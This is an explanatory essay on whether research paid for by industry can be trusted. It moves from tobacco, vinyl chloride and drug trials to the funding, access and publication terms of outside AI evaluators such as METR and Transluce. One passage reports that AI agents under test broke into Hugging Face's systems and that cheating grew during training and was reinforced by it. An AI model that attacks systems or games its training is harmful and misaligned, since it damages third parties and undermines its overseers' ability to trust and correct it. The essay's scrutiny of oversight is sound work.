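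### The tobacco industry's research committee

In December 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger reported that 44% of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar had developed skin cancer. That month the heads of the largest US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, for help.

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products did no harm. They promised to pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist "of unimpeachable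 integrity and national repute" would lead the research, and a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would advise.

The companies did appoint respected scientists to the committee. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. Other respected researchers sat on its Scientific Advisory Board, which reviewed applications from universities and hospitals and recommended grants. But the committee's first full-time chairman was a former president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and its executive secretary came from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

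In 1964, the year the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research. Under both names, it spent roughly $300 million over about four decades, and the scientists it funded published thousands of papers. Much of their work was sound basic research on how cancer and other diseases develop, but little of it addressed whether cigarettes caused them.

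From the mid-1960s the council also administered separate funding for "special projects". Company lawyers chose these projects and the scientists to carry them out, and the advisory board had no say. The lawyers wanted research they could use in court and in Congress, and scientists who would testify. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) uses leaked Brown & Williamson papers to describe how the lawyers made these choices. A reader who saw the council thanked at the end of a paper could not easily tell whether the board or the lawyers had approved the grant.

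The US Department of Justice sued the companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She found that, besides suppressing studies, they had presented the council as independent while using it for public relations and legal defense. A 1978 Philip Morris memorandum had described it as an industry "shield" set up in 1954. The companies argued that eminent scientists had awarded the grants on merit. That was largely true of the advisory board's own grants, which is why the council was so useful to the companies. An appeals court upheld the main findings against them in 2009.

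For *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991), Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers with grants from the council. The vast majority believed that smoking is addictive and causes serious, often fatal diseases. Honest researchers who accepted the evidence against cigarettes were therefore lending their names to a body whose sponsors denied it.

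Nobody in January 1954 could have read the 1978 memorandum or known about the special projects, which did not yet exist. The advertisement itself, though, answered much of what an observer needed to ask:

| Question | What an observer could tell in January 1954 |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | The cigarette companies, which signed the advertisement |
| Who chooses the researchers? | The companies would appoint the director and invite the board, but the advertisement did not explain who would award grants |
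| Who chooses the questions? | The board could only "advise", so the companies kept the formal power, but nobody outside could tell how they would use it |
| Who can end the work? | The companies, since they named no sum and no period and put no money in trust |

This showed that the committee depended on the industry. It did not prove bad faith, because sincere companies in a hurry might have set up the same kind of committee without thinking hard about its design. But the companies had the obvious alternative of offering the money to the National Cancer Institute, a federal body founded in 1937 that already gave grants for cancer research. An observer could fairly have asked why they set up their own committee instead.

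The special projects are also a reason to ask the four questions more than once. An observer who concluded in 1954 that respected scientists were choosing the grants would have been wrong about part of the programme ten years later, although the scientific board still looked much the same.

### How funding is associated with conclusions

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined the tobacco industry's influence on 106 review articles, published between 1980 and 1995, about whether other people's smoke harms health. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the article. Barnes and Bero then recorded whether each article's authors had taken tobacco industry money or joined in activities that the industry sponsored.

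| Authors' links to the tobacco industry | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that only the authors' affiliation predicted the conclusion. The odds that a review would find no harm were 88 times higher if its authors had links to the industry. The estimate is imprecise because some groups contained so few articles (95% confidence interval 16 to 477), but even an odds ratio of 16 is a very strong association.

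The study cannot show whether money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm and paid them to write and speak. Either way, the sponsor shaped which conclusions reached the public, so the distinction matters less for judging a pledge than for choosing a remedy. If money corrupts individuals, rules on personal conduct might help, but if sponsors select researchers who already agree with them, someone else has to do the selecting.

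Evidence from medicine covers many more studies and shows a smaller effect. The Cochrane systematic review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 studies with other sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 industry-sponsored ones would.

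The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. An audit of their methods would therefore miss most of whatever produced the difference. One innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials only when they already expect a drug to work. Less innocently, a company may compare its drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival, measure the outcomes most likely to look good, or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

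*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the company-sponsored comparisons, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Three drugs cannot each be better than the next in a circle, so some of the sponsors must have benefited from how they designed or reported their trials. Whoever chooses the dose and the comparison influences the result, even if the investigators who run the trial are honest.

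### Industry money without industry control

Research can still be useful when industry pays for it. In two American arrangements, companies paid much or all of the cost of studying their own hazards, gave up most of the control over the research, and received findings that hurt them.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry created it in 1980. The agency pays about half of the institute's core budget, and vehicle and engine makers pay the rest. The two funders usually want opposite things, since the agency has to defend its pollution limits and the manufacturers have to meet them. Both funders say what they would like to know, but a research committee of outside scientists chooses the studies and investigators. A separate review committee, which has no part in those choices, examines each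 final report and publishes a commentary with it. The institute's policy is to publish all its results, whichever side they help.

Its best-known work concerns fine particles, tiny airborne particles that come partly from engines. In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities Study reported that adults in the most polluted of six American cities died at a rate 26% higher than adults in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this and a larger study by the American Cancer Society when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups objected that outsiders could not check the data. The institute commissioned a team under Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, to audit both studies and reanalyze their data with other statistical methods.

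Krewski's team reported in 2000 that the original findings held up. Its estimate for the Six Cities Study was 28%, slightly above the original. It also found a stronger association among people with less education, which nobody had explained. The reanalysis was a clear loss for manufacturers that had hoped it would discredit the studies, and it was more damaging because they had helped fund the institute that organised it.

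The institute has also published findings that suited industry, which is some evidence that it does not choose its questions to please the EPA. In 2002 scientists at Johns Hopkins University found that the settings of a standard statistics program had inflated the results of their institute-funded study of air pollution in 90 American cities. Their estimate of the rise in daily deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, and to 0.21% with another method. The institute published the revised analyses.

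The C8 Science Panel came out of a lawsuit against DuPont, whose Washington Works plant in West Virginia used PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon. The chemical had got into the drinking water of communities along the Ohio River, and residents sued in 2001. In a 2004 settlement, both sides agreed to let three epidemiologists decide which diseases had a "probable link" to the chemical, with DuPont paying the costs. The residents' lawyers and DuPont's lawyers jointly chose Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland.

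The settlement defined a probable link as one that was more likely than not, given the weight of the scientific evidence. It also set the consequences before anyone knew the results. If the panel found a link, DuPont could not dispute in those residents' lawsuits that PFOA could cause the disease, though it could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's illness. If the panel found no link, the residents gave up their claims for that disease. Each side therefore had a strong reason to choose scientists whom the other could not dismiss as partisan.

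The residents used part of DuPont's payment to collect blood samples and health histories from about 69,000 people. By 2012 the panel had used these and its own studies to find probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high blood pressure in pregnancy and high cholesterol. It found no probable link to many other diseases, including several common cancers. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company that had taken over the plant, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits.

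| Arrangement | Who paid | Who chose the researchers | Who chose the questions | Who could end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco council's special projects | Cigarette companies | Company lawyers | Company lawyers | The companies |
| Health Effects Institute | Vehicle and engine makers, and the EPA | A committee of outside scientists | The same committee, after consulting both funders | Either funder could weaken it by withholding later payments |
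| C8 Science Panel | DuPont | Lawyers for DuPont and the residents, jointly | The settlement set the main one, and the panel designed the studies | Neither side alone |

Industry paid in every row. The arrangements that produced findings against their funders' interests differ from the special projects in everything else.

However, neither the vehicle makers nor DuPont gave up control unprompted. The vehicle makers shared their institute with the agency that regulated them, and DuPont was a defendant. DuPont's acceptance of a panel is weak evidence of good faith, since its lawyers may simply have thought a panel safer than a jury. Once it had signed, though, the residents would get an answer whatever its motives. The cigarette companies could have volunteered for similar terms in 1954.

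### Who pays the outside evaluators of AI

Frontier AI developers test their own models and also let some outside organisations test them. Most of these evaluators are small nonprofits, and they disagree about whose money they may take. METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It does use "significant free tokens", the units of text in which companies measure the use of their models, which amounts to free use of expensive products.

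METR now accepts no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this, along with free access to models, among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

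Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, is more permissive and publishes its funding figures. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, allows it to take money from developers, even for evaluations, if it discloses the share of its revenue they provide. As of that update, it had done no paid evaluations. It received nothing from the companies themselves in 2025, but 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

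Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models.

| Evaluator | Money from AI companies | Donations from their staff | Free use of models |
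|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Has taken none | Refuses them | Accepts |
| Transluce | Allowed with disclosure, none in 2025 | Accepts, 38% of revenue in 2025 | Allowed with disclosure |
| AVERI | Refuses it | Refuses them from executives | Accepts, from six companies |

Transluce's donors may well want tough evaluations, and some people join AI companies because they worry about the technology. But the donors' wealth probably depends on their employers' success, and Transluce would lose about a third of its income if Anthropic's staff stopped giving. Its policy is stricter about its own staff's conflicts of interest, and bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. The rule matters because many of the people able to do this work come from the companies. As Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments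 of General Purpose AI* points out, they often hold shares they cannot sell for some time.

FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, charges companies that build frontier models for its work. In *We are committed to transparency*, it says that it does this to avoid "subsidizing private actors" and that it has strict safeguards for its independence. The fairness argument is sound, because a free evaluation makes donors pay for a service that a very rich company needs. But an evaluator that earns fees also has an interest in getting the next contract, and Tech Policy Press names regular contracts from a single company as one way assessors lose their independence.

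Company funding is less troubling only if it is disclosed in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, says in *Our funding* that it takes funding and contracts from large AI companies and that it created FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark, with OpenAI. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions.

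Philanthropic funders have interests too. Several of METR's funders exist partly to reduce catastrophic risks, and they might welcome alarming results. If this biased METR's work, the bias would be against the companies, whereas tobacco funding biased research in the industry's favor. METR's published conclusions have not all been alarming. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a conclusion the company is unlikely to have welcomed.

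### Dependence on access

METR wrote that review using a private version of Anthropic's report and other confidential data, which only Anthropic could supply. An evaluator that loses one donor can look for another, but if a company refuses to let it examine an unreleased model, it can't get access elsewhere. So even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for permission to do its work.

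METR published 15 reports on the abilities of particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, and its own list of publications marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, marked as done without any company's involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers had released them for anyone to download. METR can also test a closed model after its release, as any customer can, but by then the company has already decided to sell it.

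Companies also decide which outsiders to admit. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) cites experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the relationship a "lopsided power dynamic" because no common rules set out what companies owe their evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for Transluce to work inside OpenAI for six weeks without payment. The agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve Transluce's staff and to decide whether they could see more than the agreed material. Companies have legitimate reasons to screen people who will see their secrets, but they could use the same power to turn away critics, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why someone had been refused.

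A company that controls researchers' access also has influence over the questions they study. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR published an investigation of the agents' conduct. MINT Research reports that the scope METR agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, arguably the most important question for preventing another attack. OpenAI addressed that question in its own report the same day, and admitted that cheating had increased during one training run and that training had then reinforced it. The admission was candid, but no outsider had checked the analysis behind it.

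Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in the same newsletter that outsiders should examine training runs as well as finished models. It expects developers to investigate faults that make their products worse, but to have the least reason to look into the cases where outsiders are most needed. A delaying firm would deliberately leave those cases unexamined, but a sincere firm could also miss them because its engineers are short of time.

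Technology can give evaluators back some control. In a 2026 pilot, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure section of a computer chip. The setup hid the test questions from Google and prevented AVERI from copying the model. A company that never sees the questions cannot train its model to answer them. Google still supplied the model, could have declined to take part, and controlled part of the system used to verify the chip's security.

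Brundage has suggested paying for audits from an industry-wide pool, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Either would bring AI evaluation closer to the Health Effects Institute, where vehicle makers fund researchers they do not pick. Under either, evaluators would still need a right of access that the company cannot withdraw after a report it dislikes. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest frontier AI developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028, but each developer will still choose its auditor.

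## Freedom to publish adverse results

Researchers are free to publish adverse results when the firm that paid for or hosted their work can neither stop them nor punish them for it. This freedom is distinct from independence, which concerns who controls the research, and a researcher can have either without the other. An evaluator that takes no money from a company and gets full access to its models may still be unable to tell the public what it found. Conversely, many grantees of the Council for Tobacco Research published freely, although the cigarette companies controlled the council.

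In the case of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, a manufacturer's own scientists published adverse results, while university scientists funded by the industry could not publish theirs in full. In 1961 toxicologists employed by Dow Chemical published animal experiments that found liver changes at concentrations well below the 500 parts per million (ppm) then allowed in factories. In 1969 researchers at the University of Michigan reported on a painful bone disease among PVC workers, in a study paid for by the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the American trade body. They advised enough ventilation to keep the gas below 50 ppm, and doubted that 500 ppm was safe. According to Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, in *Vinyl chloride*, the association's health committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. The article published in 1971 did not mention the doubt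 about the limit.

### Grades of publication rights

Contracts that restrict the publication of adverse results usually do so by setting out who sees a draft, what that person may remove and how long they may take, rather than by explicitly banning publication.

| Grade | What the researcher must do | What the company can do | If the company never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free publication | Nothing beyond obeying the law | Answer in public | The report is already out |
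| Comment | Send a draft by an agreed date | Suggest corrections | The researcher publishes |
| Time-limited review | Send a draft and take out confidential details of agreed kinds | Require those removals, within a set period | The researcher publishes when the period ends |
| Written approval | Obtain consent | Refuse or delay, for any reason the contract does not exclude | The report stays unpublished |
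| Secrecy | Say nothing, sometimes including that the agreement exists | Sue over any disclosure | The report stays unpublished |

The last column is the quickest way to tell a review from a veto. Under a 60-day limit, a company that dislikes a report can remove only what the contract allows, but if publication requires its written approval, it can block the report by not answering.

A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published word is true. Suppose researchers complete 20 sound studies of a product and 10 find harm. The company approves all the favourable studies and four of the others. Readers see 14 studies, of which 29% found harm, when 50% of all 20 studies did.

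Giving up the veto before the results are known is therefore a reasonably good costly signal. An observer learns much less if the company waits until it has seen the results.

### The nicotine study that Philip Morris withdrew

Victor DeNoble worked for Philip Morris and did not claim to be independent. The company hired him in 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, and help find a nicotine substitute that would act on the brain in the same way without straining the heart. To test what nicotine itself did, his team ran a tube into a vein of each rat and gave it two levers, one of which delivered nicotine. The rats pressed that lever more and more often, and kept pressing it. They stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but not when given one that blocks it only in the rest of the body.

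Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and DeNoble told his managers that the experiment did not by itself prove that nicotine was addictive. But the National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same procedure to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, given in the federal case that Judge Kessler decided in 2006, is the main source for what happened next. DeNoble asked permission to publish in autumn 1982. The draft went through research managers to the legal department in New York, and the company approved it in January 1983. *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper and scheduled it for September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it and stopped him from presenting the work to the American Psychological Association. As he recalled, they said that people in New York thought the work was sensitive and the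 timing wrong.

On 5 April 1984 a manager congratulated DeNoble on his work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals because Philip Morris was ending animal research. DeNoble remembered being told that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the following week, the cages and the data were gone. The company declined to discuss the research with the Los Angeles Times (1994).

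DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no end date. In 1985, after moving to a new job, he asked again for permission to publish, and the company refused. In 1986 he and his colleague Paul Mele sent two papers to the journal without permission and described their work at scientific meetings. A Philip Morris lawyer wrote to him twice, the second time threatening action over any further breach. One of the papers had already gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the lever study for a second time.

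*Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*, in the Deseret News, reported that the company said it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and pointed out that some of his nicotine studies had appeared. But DeNoble testified that managers encouraged him to publish only one, which found that rats did not change their behaviour when the nicotine stopped. At the time, scientists treated withdrawal symptoms as a classic mark of addiction, and his manager's memo called the finding "Most important for PM and the industry". A company can therefore truthfully say that it lets its scientists publish while it holds back some of their results.

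The withdrawal delayed the finding by about six years. Earlier experiments had also got rats to take nicotine, but they had used food to induce them, which made the results hard to interpret. In 1989 Corrigall and Coen published *Nicotine maintains robust self-administration in rats on a limited-access schedule* in the same journal. The US Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988, without the Philip Morris data. Withholding the data probably mattered more in politics. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, two weeks before DeNoble testified there.

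Almost nobody outside Philip Morris could have known about the withdrawn paper in 1983. But from the day DeNoble joined, an outsider could have asked to see the agreement that the company's scientists signed, which plainly bound them to silence for life.

### The vinyl chloride agreement

In 1970 Luigi Viola, an Italian researcher, reported that rats breathing vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm developed cancer. That concentration was sixty times the limit in American factories, so producers could still argue that workers were safe. European producers then helped pay for a much larger series of experiments by Cesare Maltoni near Bologna, which tested doses down to workplace levels.

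American companies wanted his results to plan their own tests, and they accepted secrecy to get them. Johnson (1972), in *Preliminary Notice of Meeting of the Technical Task Group*, wrote for the trade association that only members of its task group could receive the European data, and that they should feel "honor bound" to keep it inside their companies until they had formal permission to release it.

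Maltoni found cancers at 250 ppm, half the American limit. Soffritti and colleagues say that the American companies heard this at a meeting on 14 November 1972, while the Environmental Law Reporter (1975) dates the news to January 1973. The companies knew by 5 February 1973 at the latest, when an Ethyl Corporation memo, excerpted in PBS's *The Documents*, recorded that "all agreed" the results indicated a carcinogenic effect at about that level.

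A week earlier the US workplace health research agency, NIOSH, had published a request for information on the hazards of 23 substances, including vinyl chloride. The companies now had information the government was asking for, but they had agreed not to reveal it. According to *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects* (Wheeler, 1973), an internal Union Carbide memo, participants at a meeting in May noted that one of the association's letters might look like "evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information never reached the public or the government. The Dow scientist chairing the meeting pressed a representative of the British company ICI to get the Europeans' consent to use their interim data. The same companies removed a proposed limit of 50 ppm from the presentation they were preparing for NIOSH, partly because the government tended to cut such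 figures by a factor of ten.

Accounts of the meeting with NIOSH on 17 July 1973 conflict. Soffritti and colleagues say that the companies mentioned Viola's results at 30,000 ppm but left out Maltoni's at 250 ppm. The trade association's notes (Best 1973, *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*) record that the ICI representative, in reply to a question, gave 250 ppm as the lowest dose that had produced tumours. The notes date from two days after the meeting, before anyone had to defend what had happened there. But NIOSH's notes did not confirm them, and William Lloyd wrote in a 1974 letter that, as best he could determine, nobody at the agency had known of the 250 ppm result before 22 January that year.

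Even by the association's account, officials learned the most important number only because one of them asked. They also heard that there was so far no reason to suspect a threat to human health. In a memo that week, Union Carbide noted with satisfaction that the chances of "precipitous action" by NIOSH had fallen.

The companies were meanwhile acting on what they knew. Dow and Ethyl told NIOSH that they no longer sold vinyl chloride as a propellant for spray cans, a use that had exposed hairdressers and their customers. The market was small and the possible liability unlimited, according to minutes from January 1973 excerpted by PBS. The minutes also record a concern that discouraging the use too insistently might draw "premature attention" to the risk in factories.

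On 22 January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich told the government that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a very rare liver cancer. Maltoni presented his results at a federal hearing in February. On 5 April, 73 days after Goodrich's disclosure, the US workplace safety regulator cut the limit to 50 ppm, and it later cut it to 1 ppm. The industry had predicted that so strict a limit would cost up to $90 billion, but a later analysis put the cost at $278 million.

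Secrecy therefore delayed protection by at most about a year, and perhaps less, because officials might have acted more slowly on evidence from rats than they did after workers had died. Maltoni had described his early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, and regulators do not seem to have noticed. The workers whose deaths Goodrich reported had breathed the gas for years before the agreement, so it did not cause their deaths. But it kept others working for up to about a year longer under a limit that their employers had good reason to think unsafe.

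### Publication clauses in drug trials

Medicine is the field where researchers have counted such clauses, because ethics committees keep each trial's protocol (its written plan). *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined 44 protocols that Copenhagen committees approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of them limited what the investigators could publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits.

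A larger study by Kasenda and colleagues (2016), *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, covered 647 trials approved between 2000 and 2003 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned publication rights, 86% let the company review or reject manuscripts. That figure counts both rights to comment and rights to refuse, so the share of protocols that gave the company a veto could be lower.

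Neither study shows how often companies used these powers. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) came closer by comparing journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration files. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as the agency had judged them, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and 22 were not published. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared successful, compared with 51% in the agency's analysis. Contracts cannot explain all of this, since authors and journal editors also lose interest in disappointing results.

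Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared a best-selling thyroid drug with cheaper versions under a contract with its maker, Boots, that required the company's written consent to publish. She found them interchangeable. Boots attacked the quality of her study for years, and in January 1995 she withdrew her paper from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* under threat of a lawsuit. It appeared in 1997. Drummond Rennie, an editor at the journal, told the story in *Thyroid Storm* (1997).

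In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish studies whose sponsors could withhold the results. When Mello and colleagues surveyed 107 American medical schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), more than 85% said they would reject a contract that let a sponsor decide whether to publish. The schools could refuse because drug companies needed their doctors and patients. Small AI evaluators have much less bargaining power because AI companies own the models.

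### OpenAI's contract with outside testers

An appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's terms for testers, so outsiders can assess them. Testers keep the right to use their work in research and academic publications if the use is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential without permission, and has OpenAI's approval "in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

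The agreement defines confidential information very broadly, to include OpenAI's unreleased models, everything they produce, and whatever the tester creates by using them. If a tester finds that an unreleased model gives dangerous help with a weapon, that finding immediately becomes OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so a tester would need OpenAI's consent even to describe the restrictions it worked under.

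Another extract is less restrictive. It ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results obtained from a publicly available version of the model. A tester could therefore repeat an experiment after release and publish the result, although a finding about danger is most useful before then. Two years is also a long time in a field where companies replace their models every few months. This extract calls the outsider a "Researcher" and the publication clause calls it a "Supplier", so the two may come from different contracts, and some testers may have no time limit on their duty of confidentiality.

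OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy", but the clause doesn't limit approval to those grounds and sets no deadline for a reply, so it belongs in the table's row for written approval. Confidentiality can justify removing a detail, but accuracy is a poor reason for a veto, because a company that spots a mistake can point it out in comments or publish a rebuttal. Boots's complaints about Dong's study were also about accuracy.

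OpenAI has so far behaved better than the clause requires. It approved reports by METR and the security firm Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on its o1 model, and it says that payment never depends on a tester's results. Publishing the extracts also counts in its favour. But readers see only the approved reports, and OpenAI did not say how many it had refused or changed.

### Staff who leave, and staff whom OpenAI dismissed

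Employees know more than outside testers, and a company can restrict what they say even after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the previous month, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

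Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days the company dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it.

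Altman said OpenAI had never used the power, but that is weak reassurance, because staff who believed the threat stayed quiet. The company's quick retreat counts for more, as does the fact that it came only after a reporter had found the clause. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, without tying them to equity, and said that summer that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

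A harder case arose in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The matter partly concerned work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

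Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said managors had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. They gave no details and put nothing in writing, he said. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said managers had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

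OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company said it forgave good-faith mistakes, had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement.

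Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism from these researchers, and on 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. That makes it less likely that he lost his job for criticism alone, though a company might mind private disclosures to an investigator far more than public opinions. Korbak's account, if right, counts against OpenAI, because it is hard to see why the company would not tell him which communications broke the rules. An employer has good reasons not to publish its case against a former employee, but it can still give the employee that case in writing.

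OpenAI's remaining staff know that contact with an evaluator can end a career, and unless the company has told them more than it told Korbak, they don't know which contacts are dangerous. OpenAI could reduce their fear by publishing its rules on what staff may tell outside assessors and letting a neutral person hear disputes.

### When secrecy is legitimate

Some secrecy is reasonable. DeNoble testified that drug companies routinely hold back research until they have their patents. He objected that Philip Morris held back a study that had nothing to do with a product, only because the company disliked the result. In AI, a report that explained exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Details of how a company trained a model are valuable to its rivals, and a test is no longer useful if its questions leak. A developer that let testers publish anything might be careless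 with other people's safety.

One answer is to let the company remove only details of kinds agreed in advance, and never merely because a finding is unfavourable. The published report would also have to disclose that the company had something removed, and on what grounds.

METR's review of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, shows how disclosure works in practice. METR had recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous, and concluded that OpenAI had only partly done so. A draft of the review mentioned differences between an early version of OpenAI's paper and the published one. OpenAI, which treats early versions as confidential, asked METR to remove the passage. METR removed it but kept its criticism, said that its conclusions had not changed, and described the deletion in a footnote, so readers could tell roughly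 what was missing.

They could not learn whether OpenAI would have enforced the same rule against a favorable finding, so the part of the rule about motive is hard to enforce. A better check is whether the company treats favorable and unfavorable results of the same kind alike. If it lets evaluators publish an unreleased model's reassuring score on a test, it cannot call an alarming score on that test a trade secret. The agreed list of confidential details also has to be narrow, because under the definition in OpenAI's extracts, almost any finding about an unreleased model would qualify for removal.

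*Good News and Bad News* (1981), by the economist Paul Milgrom, explains why companies may disclose even unfavorable information. Suppose an evaluator gives each model a safety score from 1 to 10, and companies may hide their scores but not falsify them. If every company hid its score, the public would assume an average of 5.5, so companies with a 6 or more would gain by revealing theirs. The hidden scores would then average 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would reveal theirs too. This continues until only the company with a 1 has any reason to hide its score, which the public can then infer.

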